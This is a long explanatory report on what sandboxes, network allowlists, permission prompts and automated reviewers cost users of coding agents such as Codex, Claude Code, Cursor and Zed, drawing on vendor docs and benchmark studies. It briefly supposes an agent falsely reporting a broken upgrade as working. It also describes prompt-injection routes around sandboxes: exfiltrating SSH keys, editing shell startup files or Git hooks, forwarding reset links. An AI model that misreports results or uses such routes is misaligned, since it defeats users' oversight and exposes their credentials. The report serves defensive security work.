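# What sandboxing, network isolation and permission prompts cost the users of coding agents

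## How coding agents are restricted, and where the cost arises

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the agent in the code editor Cursor, and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works on it, either on the developer's own computer or on a rented one. A wrong command can delete files or send a password to a stranger, so the makers of these tools limit what the agents can do. They run the agent's commands in a sandbox, restrict its access to the network, and have the program ask the user for permission before it acts. These limits cause some tasks to fail and others to take longer, and somebody has to set them up. The size of these effects has to be measured, and many of the measurements come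 from companies that sell the agents.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works, and the other agents follow much the same pattern. The program sends the model a long text containing the user's request, a list of available tools and a description of the machine. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program then runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Restrictions are possible because the model never acts on the machine directly. Each one applies at the point where the program turns the model's request into a command.

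Most of the agent's usefulness comes from the shell, which runs commands as if the developer had typed them. For the request "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a typical sequence: run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The last step matters most because it shows whether the edit worked. Without a shell, the model can still write a plausible fix, but the developer has to test it and report the result. Network access also matters, because modern software consists largely of other people's libraries, which a package manager (the program that installs libraries) downloads from the internet. Cursor lets its cloud agents run every terminal command without approval so that they can run tests repeatedly, but it warns that this also gives attackers a way to steal code.

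### Sandbox, network limits and permission prompts

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can read, write or reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. The lightest kind uses tools that the operating system already offers, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent's program runs each command under a profile of permitted actions, and the operating system blocks everything else. A common profile lets commands write only in the workspace, which is the project folder the agent is meant to work in. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also apply to any program a command starts, including package managers and test runners. A container, such as a Docker container, gives the agent a separate file system but shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic's guide to isolating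 Claude Code rates it as the strongest separation.

Sandboxes also differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while its file-editing tools and any outside tools the user has connected run directly on the host. A container or virtual machine encloses the whole program. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that built-in isolation ranged from a dedicated sandboxing component in Codex to none in some agents.

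An egress restriction limits outgoing network connections. The strictest version gives the agent's commands no network access at all. A looser version lets them contact only the addresses on a list, called an allowlist. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a small server outside the sandbox that passes traffic on. The proxy checks each requested domain, and Claude Code asks the user about new ones. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex in the cloud can also limit the types of request, so that a command can fetch data but cannot upload it in the usual way. The allowlists consist mostly of servers that distribute libraries. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, put the number of package-management domains in Codex's preset list at 71.

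A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (Dworken and Weller-Davies, 2025) explains. Suppose the agent reads a web page that contains a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to redirect it. If network access is open, the agent could read the developer's SSH keys (the files that log a developer in to other machines) and send them out. If only the network is restricted, the agent could still change a file that later runs outside the sandbox. For example, it could add a line to the shell's startup file, which would run with the developer's full network access the next time the developer opens a terminal. Anthropic's sandbox software therefore blocks writes to startup files and to certain configuration files even inside the project.

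A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before it runs. A sandbox limits what a command can access while it is running. Many tools combine the two by letting commands run inside the sandbox without a prompt. When a command needs access to something outside the sandbox, the agent requests an escalation, which is permission to run that one action outside it.

Users can reduce the number of prompts with an allow rule, a saved setting that lets every command matching a pattern run without a prompt. Anthropic suggests such rules for trusted commands like `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. However, the rule checks only the wording of the command. `npm test` executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent can edit those files, so the rule also lets the agent run its own code without a prompt.

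Bypass mode turns off permission prompts and, in some tools, the sandbox too. Codex's full-access setting turns off both. Claude Code's bypass flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic tells users to run sessions that use it only inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. Some tools also offer an automated reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

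### One task under four settings

In an invented example, the developer of a small web shop asks an agent to upgrade a library and run the tests. The new version has renamed a function, which breaks some of the shop's code. One of the tests contacts a payment company's test server. In both sandbox settings, commands inside the boundary run without prompts.

| Step | Prompt for every action | Sandbox without network | Sandbox with allowlist | Bypass mode |
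|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the code for uses of the library | Waits for approval | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Change the version number | Waits for approval | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Download the new version | Waits for approval | Fails | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Waits for approval | Runs with the old version; payment test fails | Runs; payment test fails | Runs |
| Correct the code | Waits for approval | Has no useful test results to work from | Runs | Runs |
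| Run the tests again | Waits for approval | Same as before | Payment test still fails | Runs; all tests pass |

With a prompt for every action, the task succeeds as long as the user stays nearby. The user gives six approvals, each taking at most a few seconds. The main delay is the time before the user notices that the agent has stopped. A developer who types the request and goes to lunch comes back to an agent that is still waiting for permission to search the code. Rules that allow searches and test runs without a prompt would reduce the six prompts to three.

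In a sandbox without network access, the task fails at the download. The agent may then request an escalation, which turns the failure into a single prompt, or it may run the same command over and over. Haugland and two co-authors at Cursor (2026) report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's agent repeated commands in this way, and that it improved once the error messages named the restriction responsible. In the worst case, a careless agent could report that the upgrade broke nothing, because the old library is still on the disk and the tests that depend on it pass.

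Codex in the cloud partly solves this problem. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a setup script first runs with internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the user has chosen otherwise. This works well when a project's libraries stay the same, but it helps little with an upgrade, because the script installs the versions the project listed before the agent changed them. The user would have to put the new version in the script beforehand, which is a good part of the task.

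If the allowlist includes the library's download server, the agent can download the library, correct the renamed function and test the correction. The payment test still fails because nobody has put the payment company on the list. If the agent blames the upgrade for that failure, it may start changing code that was fine. Adding the payment company's address may not be enough to fix the test. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex internet access not working*, one user could not get tests to reach Alpaca, an outside trading service, and another replied that the test program needed an extra setting to send its traffic through the proxy. A further user had switched on internet access with an allowlist and still saw requests fail. A few forum posts cannot show how common this problem is, but they do show that a connection can fail even when the allowlist is correct.

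In bypass mode, the agent finishes first and without input from the user, but it would have done the same if the new version of the library had included an installation script that copied the developer's keys to a stranger's server.

### Four costs, and what they buy

The example contains four separate costs, the most obvious of which is a failed task. Haugland notes that many terminal commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic test and build steps, so routine work can fail too. Users can easily miss a failure when the agent works around it without saying so. When the firewall blocks a request from GitHub's cloud agent, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change, so the user at least knows that something was missing (*Customize the agent firewall*). Measuring how often restrictions cause failures requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the limits.

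Time spent waiting is harder to measure because the agent's idle time and the demand on the user's attention are separate. A user who watches the screen loses little time on each prompt but can do little else, while one who leaves gets other work done as the agent waits. Haugland points to engineers who run several agents at once, have to switch between their prompts, and read them less carefully as they accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue. Letting an agent escalate replaces a failed download with a pause, and forbidding escalation brings back the failure. A company that counts only prompts, or only failed tasks, can therefore report an improvement when it has only exchanged one problem for the other.

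Users have to configure the limits to fit each project. To run a whole Claude Code session inside Anthropic's sandbox software, the user first has to grant write access to the project, Claude Code's own configuration and a folder for temporary files, and allow the domains the session needs. If the settings file is missing, the software still starts, but with the network closed, so Anthropic warns users that a clean start doesn't prove their settings loaded. Codex users on Linux have to install bubblewrap, and on some versions of Linux they may also have to change a system security setting. Cloud services take over part of this work, but according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, users still have to change the settings when a project needs domains outside the default list, its own environment variables or extra libraries. Most of this work comes at the start of a project, before the agent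 has done anything useful, and there is more whenever the project starts using a new outside service.

Computing overhead is the extra time and memory that isolation uses. For light sandboxes it looks negligible. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox built from standard Linux features, reports about 5 milliseconds of added startup time. A complete run took about 6 milliseconds and was 44 times faster than with Docker, which implies roughly a quarter of a second for Docker. Even that is short compared with the time a large model usually takes to respond. The evaluation is preliminary, and the tool's developers ran it on their own workstation, but the overhead would have to be far larger than reported for users to notice it.

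Heavier isolation has greater drawbacks. Cursor rejected virtual machines for its macOS sandbox because of their startup delay and memory use. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between a program and the real one. According to *Sandlock*, build tools run more slowly under gVisor and some software is incompatible with it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites under 30% overhead on most tested queries for IsolateGPT. That system separates third-party apps that share a language model, so the figure is weak evidence of the overhead of running a test suite in a sandbox.

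Changing the sandbox settings can also create a less visible overhead, repeated computation by the model. The provider can reuse earlier computation as long as each new prompt begins exactly as the previous one did, and Codex's prompt describes the sandbox near the beginning. Rewriting that description when the settings change would force the provider to process the conversation again. Bolin explains that Codex instead adds a new message at the end, which avoids most of the repeated computation.

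*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that isolation can also help the agent, because a sandbox simplifies its surroundings by removing irrelevant material and making the workspace easier to inspect. This argument is based on the sandbox's design, and only a comparison of agents' results with and without a sandbox could show whether the benefit is large enough to notice.

In exchange for these costs, the limits protect files, credentials and outside systems. A sandbox guards the rest of the disk but leaves the project exposed, because the agent has to change the project to work on it. Claude Code copies files before it edits them so that the user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that these copies can't reverse an action on a remote database or a live service.

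No one can take back a credential once it has left the machine, either. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a script that an attacker has planted for the agent to run. A single line that looks like routine diagnostics sends the latest code change to an outside server. An allowlist that omits the attacker's server stops that script, but it does not stop every leak, because any permitted destination that accepts data can also receive stolen data. Protection is most valuable where the damage is permanent, and in those cases limiting network access and withholding credentials help more than limiting file access.

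How much these limits burden users matters because one influential view of AI safety depends on people keeping them in place. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separate capability, what an AI system can do, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capability to keep growing and want to make AI safe by controlling its power, partly through the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. In a podcast interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said that power depends partly on the environment, which "is something that we control". Coding agents are a fair test of this view, since the same model can have very different powers depending on a setting that the user can change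 in seconds. The opposing worry is that users will hand over the power because the limits are a nuisance. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They write that human approval of every action tends to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe competitor, and they call the wish to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the resulting errors to hold it in check. Haugland writes that users who automatically approve commands get significantly more powerful agents. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents another sandbox for coding agents, reports that most users run no sandbox at all, but calls its evidence anecdotal. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is easier to sustain if good limits take only a few minutes of setup and an occasional prompt than if they prevent a large share of the tasks people want done, because users would then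 have to accept a worse tool to avoid a danger most of them have never encountered.

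## Default settings in commercial agents

Coding agents come with default limits set by the vendor, and these differ a good deal between products. The table compares them using OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* and Zed's *Sandboxing*, which covers the agent built into the Zed code editor. Vendors revise these settings often, so each row has a date or a version.

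| Product | File access | Network | Prompts | Bypass mode, or nearest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local (June 2026) | Writes only in the workspace; `.git` and Codex's own settings folders are read-only | None for commands; web search uses a stored index | Before writing outside the workspace or using the network | `--yolo`, short for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` |
| Codex, cloud (June 2026) | An isolated container that OpenAI manages | Open during setup, closed while the agent works | Users choose network access in advance for each environment | Full internet access |
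| Claude Code, local (November 2026) | Edits in the working directory; no sandbox on shell commands unless the user turns it on | No technical limit; an automated reviewer checks commands | Few: mainly the first read outside the working directory, and after repeated blocks | `bypassPermissions`, or `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Claude Code, web (November 2026) | A virtual machine that Anthropic manages | A default allowlist | Depend on the mode selected in the app | A wider allowlist |
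| Cursor 2.0, macOS (January 2026) | Reads the disk, except files the user has excluded; writes in the workspace and `/tmp` | None | Before running a command outside the sandbox | "Auto-run network access" |
| Zed, from release 1.14 | Reads most of the disk; writes in the project, except Git's own files | None | Before reaching a server, writing elsewhere or leaving the sandbox | `allow_unsandboxed` |

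In four of the six rows, the agent's commands have no network access while it works. Local Claude Code is the only agent that relies on a second model's judgement instead of the operating system. Cursor's row covers only its Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra plans, because Cursor had not yet extended the sandbox to Team and Enterprise customers. GitHub's cloud agent also works behind a firewall, with the warnings about blocked requests described earlier.

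### Codex on the developer's machine

Codex's default preset, Auto, lets the agent read files, edit them and run commands in the workspace without prompts. The agent asks for approval before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Codex recommends Auto only for folders under version control, where a bad edit is easier to undo. For other folders it recommends read-only access, and it may start read-only until the user marks the folder as trusted.

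Even inside the workspace, the agent cannot write to `.git`, the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. It must therefore leave the sandbox to save a commit, which is often the last step of a task. Zed also protects this folder, explaining that an agent could otherwise plant a hook, a script that Git later runs outside the sandbox.

One line in a settings file gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. To allow only certain addresses, a user must also turn on a network proxy, which is off by default. The proxy blocks all outside servers until the user lists the ones to allow. It blocks even a listed name if that name leads to a private network address, which could cause failures at a company that keeps its libraries on an internal server. It also blocks connections to the developer's own machine until the user adds an exception, so a test that calls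 a local web server can fail. Limiting access safely therefore takes more work than opening it fully, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to leave it unrestricted.

The agent can still look things up while the network is closed. By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. In the web shop example, the agent could search the library's documentation for the renamed function's new name. It still could not download the new version, and for a library released that morning the index might hold nothing useful. Using the index makes it harder for an attacker to expose the agent to a prompt injection, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. In full-access mode, search uses live pages by default. A user who only wants to avoid the prompts can turn them off and keep both the sandbox and the index,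 but Codex then has to work within those limits.

### Codex in the cloud

The online setup phase usually lets the agent run a project's existing tests offline afterwards. Users can store passwords and keys in a cloud environment for the setup phase, but Codex removes them before the agent starts, so a prompt injection that reaches the agent cannot steal them. The agent therefore cannot run a test that needs one of those keys, even with internet access switched on. If the web shop's payment test needed a secret key, it would fail in Codex cloud because the agent lacks both the key and, by default, internet access.

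### What OpenAI gives its own staff

OpenAI uses looser settings for its own engineers than the ones it ships, with one exception. In a post of 8 May, OpenAI (2026) describes a network policy that allows expected addresses without a prompt, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings allow OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login server. They block pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, which makes it a convenient place to send stolen data. They also let Codex connect to programs on the same machine, which a customer's proxy blocks by default. Web search uses only the stored index.

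The staff settings give write access to a whole development folder, so an engineer who works on several projects gets fewer approval requests. An automated reviewer answers many of the remaining requests. Other rules let common harmless commands, such as those for viewing a proposed code change on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. However, staff can choose only the read-only or the workspace-writing sandbox, not the full access that any customer can select with `--yolo`.

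The policy suggests that a closed network, with a person answering every request to open it, hindered daily work more than OpenAI wanted. It also shows that a company can remove much of that friction while keeping the sandbox, if it employs people to maintain the lists and rules. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks a request or prompts the user, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Those counts would be direct evidence of the policy's burden on users, but the post doesn't include them.

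### Cursor and Zed

Cursor built its sandbox because allow rules had become too broad. It mentions that rules for `zsh`, which starts a new shell, and even `find`, a search command, gave the agent more power than intended. Cursor chose to let commands run automatically in a sandbox with no network access instead of writing finer rules. It expected this to reduce approvals. Separate options let users restore the two abilities they are most likely to miss, writing to Git and using the network. For models that did not support the sandbox, Cursor fell back on the old rules.

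Zed turned its sandbox on for all users with release 1.14. When the agent needs more access, the prompt shows what it wants and the reason it gives, and the user can approve the request once, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently. This works well for a request to reach a single website. Other tasks run into limits that a user would not easily guess from the words "no network":

- On macOS and Linux, approval for a particular server works only for programs that send their traffic through Zed's proxy. SSH, which many developers use to reach their code repositories, may still fail.
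- Sandboxed commands cannot talk to a container service such as Docker on the same machine, so a test suite that starts its own database in a container may not run.
- On Linux, Zed clears the temporary folder between commands, and a file the agent left there for its next step is gone.
- No approval lets a sandboxed command write to Git's files. The user has to let the command run without the sandbox.

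Two developers with the same version of Zed and the same settings can also have quite different protection, depending on their machines. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs, and the user can allow access only to the whole network or none of it. On Linux, if bubblewrap is missing or fails, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and put a warning in the tool's output.

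### How Claude Code stopped asking

Claude Code originally required the user's approval by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as purposefully conservative and acknowledges that developers could not start a large task and walk away. In October 2025 Anthropic added the sandbox that Dworken and Weller-Davies described, but users had to turn it on themselves.

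Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. The mode uses an automated reviewer that Anthropic calls the classifier. Auto mode reached the Pro plan in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic, and all users on 10 July. That summer Anthropic renamed the ask-first mode from "default" to "Manual". Manual is now rarely the default, but its value in the settings file is still `default`.

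Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching. Auto mode stayed optional at first for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider, so that administrators could review the change.

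Auto mode has since become the default for Enterprise users of Claude Code too. According to the changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the new default took effect on third-party cloud providers on 25 September and on every plan and provider on 28 September, for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Administrators can still turn auto mode off, and organisations that use Anthropic's set-up for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of the Claude apps the following week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It gave no date for Enterprise but promised to email administrators before the change.

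Scripts are another exception. When a program runs Claude Code unattended, the session starts in Manual mode and denies any action that needs approval, unless the developer has approved it in advance or provided another way to answer approval requests. A task that would have waited for a person's approval in the terminal fails instead.

### What auto mode permits and refuses

Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory, except for some protected files. The first read outside that directory triggers a prompt. Claude Code sends most other actions, chiefly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

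The web shop's developer would get back nearly everything the stricter settings took away. The classifier's rules let the agent install libraries listed in the project's own files. With the sandbox off, Claude Code does not block the tests from reaching the payment company's server. The agent can also push finished work to the project's repository, including the main branch, which may be more freedom than a cautious developer wants.

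A long list of refusals replaces most prompts. By default, the classifier blocks deployments to live systems, force pushes (which overwrite shared history), commands that would discard unsaved work, and pull requests (proposed code changes) to repositories the user has not named. Some of these will be actions the user wanted. Anthropic explains that the classifier initially trusts only the working directory and its configured remote repositories. Writing to a team's cloud storage therefore fails until somebody lists that storage as trusted. An engineer at a large company may need an administrator's help with this on the first day, though a lone developer with one repository may never notice the restriction.

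Users can lift some blocks in conversation, but they have to be specific. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough, because the message has to name the branch. Users can also add a restriction by saying "don't push", and the classifier then blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. In a long session, however, Claude Code condenses the conversation to save space, and the restriction can be lost if the message that stated it is removed. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

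The sandbox remains optional and can work together with the classifier. A sandboxed command starts with no network access, and the agent names the addresses that the command needs. The classifier reviews the command and the addresses together, and if it approves them, that command alone can reach those addresses. The user doesn't have to write an allowlist in advance, but depends on the classifier to recognise a bad address.

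On the web, protection depends more on the virtual machine and its allowlist. The agent can reach the listed addresses while it works, so it can fetch a new version of a library halfway through a task if the library's server is on the list. Codex cloud cannot do that by default. Anthropic explains that a separate proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine and issues limited credentials for the repository, so the agent can push code without holding the token. This is better than deleting the secret because the token is protected and the agent can still use the service, but it requires a proxy built for that service.

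Anthropic's engineers seem content with auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode" there. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both have their engineers work with an automated reviewer, but as of June 2026 Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI also requires its staff to use the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's new default works without one.

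### Agents that operate a desktop or browser

A computer-use agent reads the screen, clicks and types, so it can work in programs that weren't designed for agents. In Codex, the user approves the apps it may operate. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that these requests go to the user even when the automated reviewer is on. However, the reviewer can answer for the user when the agent's browser tool asks to open a new site. Codex also requires approval for an action through a connected service if the service labels that action destructive. This rule doesn't cover destructive actions that lack the label. OpenAI's list of reviewed actions does not mention purchases, so a user who lets the agent into a shop's website may not get a second prompt before it pays.

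Claude in Chrome, the extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser, asks permission before browser actions. The user can stop repeated requests by allowing a site for the rest of the session. Anthropic extended these prompts to every VS Code session on 9 October 2026. In auto mode, the classifier's rules permit visits to an address the user has named and block actions that could send page content or passwords to another site. Some actions still need the user's approval in auto mode. For example, a connected tool can require the user's direct consent, and an allow rule does not override that requirement.

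Anthropic has also changed how Cowork, its agent for general office work, handles flagged actions on approved sites. Since 14 October, cloud sessions have prompted the user instead of refusing the action outright. The change doesn't apply in auto mode, and an organisation's own settings override it. Like an escalation in a coding agent, the prompt interrupts the user instead of letting the task fail.

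A sandbox helps much less with this kind of work. Suppose a user asks an agent to obtain a refund by email, and the mail account is already open in the browser. The agent needs network access to the mail provider, and with that access it can send, forward or delete messages with the user's full authority, without changing any files on the disk. An incoming message might contain a prompt injection instructing the agent to forward a password-reset link to a stranger. The sandbox would allow this because connections to the mail provider are permitted. A virtual machine with a fresh browser would prevent the theft only until the user logged in to the mail account, which the agent needs to request the refund.

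Most of the protection here has to come from controlling the agent's individual actions, whether a person or a reviewer does it. Approving a whole app or website is coarse, because one approval of the mail account covers both reading a newsletter and forwarding a password reset link. Asking before every message would be safer, but a user who has to read each one still does much of the work.

### Defaults as evidence

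A default gives some indication of how much friction a vendor thinks its customers will tolerate. Claude Code's changelog records two changes in which Anthropic chose to refuse a command rather than leave the agent waiting. In September 2026 it changed the prompt for dangerous deletions, which appears even in bypass mode. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code now denies the command, suggests that the agent rewrite it, and carries on. On 3 November Anthropic added a prompt that appeared before a web or shell tool sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later it narrowed this check to refuse one kind of shell command without asking, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop.

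Friction is only one influence on these choices. OpenAI may have closed Codex's network as much for fear of a well-publicised data theft as because of any estimate of what users will tolerate. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for auto mode, which it presents as a way to make models built for long tasks more practical to leave running for hours.

Defaults are much weaker evidence of what people run. Administrators can set a different mode for a whole company, and individual users can keep their old setting when the default changes. Users can also routinely override the default. A week before auto mode became the default, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.

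## Agents tested with and without restrictions

In a paired test, the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without a restriction. The model, the program around it and the time limit stay the same, so a consistent difference in tasks solved, time taken or tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) must come from the restriction. The agent has to attempt each task several times under each setting, because it can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

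Haugland reports that while Cursor was building its sandbox, it ran agents with and without sandboxing on Cursor Bench, its internal benchmark. These runs exposed the repeated commands described earlier, and scores "improved significantly" once the error messages named the restriction and, in some cases, recommended an escalation. Cursor didn't publish how much sandboxing lowered scores at first or how much the new messages raised them, so outsiders can't tell whether a gap remained. Its figure of 40% fewer stops measures interruptions, not finished tasks. Part of the drop in scores occurred because agents couldn't tell why a command had failed, and clearer messages recovered some of it without loosening the sandbox.

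### Twelve agents under a strict security policy

The largest paired test with published numbers comes from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. They work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the runs. They tested 12 pairings of a model with an agent program, among them Claude Code, Codex and xAI's Grok Build, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are command-line jobs such as compiling a program or configuring a web server. Each pairing tried every task three times under each of three settings:

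- In the open setting, the agent ran as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, and could reach any address and write to any file.
- The middle setting took away root and left the network and the disk open.
- The strictest setting also cut the network down to an allowlist of 205 domains, adapted from the default list of Claude Code on the web. It made most of the disk read-only and closed the remaining routes to extra privileges.

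All 12 pairings solved fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest setting. The drop in success ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The cost of running the model rose by between 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167% (Grok 4.5). A company that compared only success rates would see that Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop but miss that it also had the largest cost increase.

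Most of this loss comes from removing root access rather than restricting the network. A simple average of the 12 published success rates is about 74% in the open setting, 61% without root and 59% under the strictest policy, so removing root accounts for about 12 of the 14 points. Developers don't normally work as root on their own machines, and the sandboxes in Codex and Cursor don't remove root access. The remaining two points aren't a clean estimate of the effect of the network and file limits, because a task that already fails without root can't show whether a blocked download would also have made it fail. For this reason, Davidovich and colleagues don't attribute the strictest setting's effect to any one limit.

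Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six told the agent to put files in a protected system folder, and the seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing site, which was not on the allowlist. Without those seven, the losses range from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The researchers then checked whether the benchmark's own reference solutions still worked under the policy. On the 50 tasks where they did, agents' success rate fell slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs averaged 2.6 times those in the open setting. The researchers wrote a permitted solution for each of those 32 tasks, which shows they were still solvable. An organisation could do the same check by running a known solution under its policy before it gives similar work to an agent.

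The restricted agents rarely gave up early. They more often ran out of time (16.4% of runs on the solvable tasks, up from 12.0%) or finished with a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%). When they succeeded, they took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens than the same pairing did on the same task in the open setting. The researchers also ran two tasks 100 times per setting with GPT-5.6 Luna. With restrictions, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and the success rate stayed at 84% on one but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all of the added cost came from workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

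Cursor's problem with repeated commands also occurred here. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, and an agent's commands tried the same blocked address up to 86 times in a single run. Package managers retry failed downloads automatically, so the model did not choose all of these attempts. The researchers deliberately did not describe the policy to the agents, and blocked requests returned only a standard web error. A product that describes its sandbox to the agent and has a user available to approve escalations should have smaller losses than those measured here.

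### One limit at a time

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effects of individual restrictions. It tested six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, by switching the agents' own security settings on and off one by one. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2, and ran each task ten times per setting. The tasks also contained planted attacks, such as a library that sends data to an outsider when the agent installs it. Separate checks measured how much of the legitimate work was completed and how much of the attack succeeded.

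| Limit | Tasks | Legitimate checks passed, without → with the limit | Attack checks that succeeded, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 2 | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| File access only in permitted folders | 4 | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Read-only mode | 2 | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 2 | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Approval requests, answered by a second model | 2 | 95.4% → 77.1% | 95.6% → 29.2% |

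Without network access, the agents passed 162 fewer checks, 161 of which were for steps that required the network. They passed 436 of the 480 checks on code they wrote on the machine, compared with 437 when they had access. They also used about 42% more tokens in total, though the change varied widely by agent. Qwen Code used six times as many, while gptme, a small open-source agent, used a third fewer.

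Both network tasks were designed to need the network. One required the agent to repair a project's list of library versions and install from it, which is impossible without a package server. The 24.5-point loss was therefore measured only on work that depends on the network, and it doesn't show how common such work is. No public study appears to vary only network access across a broad range of ordinary coding tasks.

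The limit on file access seems to have had little effect on the average legitimate score, but its effect on attacks differed between agents. In Claude Code and Qwen Code it stopped almost none of the attacks, so it was probably blocking very little of anything. In Codex and gptme it stopped every attack, while the legitimate score rose by 1.4 points in Codex and fell by 2.2 in gptme. Those two agents are the better evidence that keeping an agent's writes inside the workspace interferes little with legitimate work, at least on the four tasks tested.

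The results in the approval row are harder to apply to real users because a second model stood in for the person. How much approval requests lowered scores also depended heavily on the agent program. Codex and Claude Code scored about the same with and without them, whereas gptme, Qwen Code and Copilot lost between 31 and 45 points.

Less controlled comparisons can produce much larger gaps. Claude Code, which could install any package, solved 56.1% of the 57 scientific imaging tasks in *Imaging-101* (2026), while the best sandboxed model solved 29.8%. But the sandboxed models ran in a different agent program, which could explain some or all of the gap, so the paper keeps the two results separate.

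Wider web access made little difference to final success in two small tests outside coding. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code on 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences. An automated judge credited it with five solutions both with and without web access, though partial results rose from 59 to 68 with access. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested computer use on 25 everyday digital tasks. Codex passed 32.0% of them whether it could operate a browser or only search.

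### How often the work needs a download

Network access hardly matters in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark. Of its 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) identified only nine whose tests time out offline but pass with network access. However, the agent starts each task in a prepared container with the project's libraries already installed, so it doesn't have to download them. *Arctic-SWE* also removed the nine tasks from its scores. This makes sense for comparing models, but the remaining tasks can't be used to measure how much a closed network hinders agents.

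Terminal-Bench leaves more of the preparation to the agent. Davidovich and colleagues found that 36 of its 89 reference solutions fetch something from the internet. Their allowlist covered only 9 of the 30 domains involved, but the network limit alone made just one task impossible, because a permitted server usually had an equivalent file. This is a good reason to prefer a broad allowlist to a closed network, although finding the substitute takes time and tokens.

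Whether a blocked download matters also depends on what the agent is expected to do. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software documentation offline, includes an audit of 683 runs on tasks that no agent had completed acceptably. Network requests were blocked in 73 of these runs. Only 10 of the 73 needed outside information to produce a correct change, and in most of the others the agent was trying to install libraries, build the documentation or run automatic checks. Those blocks can be considered harmless in a benchmark because a correct answer was still possible, but they might matter to a developer because the agent would have used the blocked steps to find its own mistakes.

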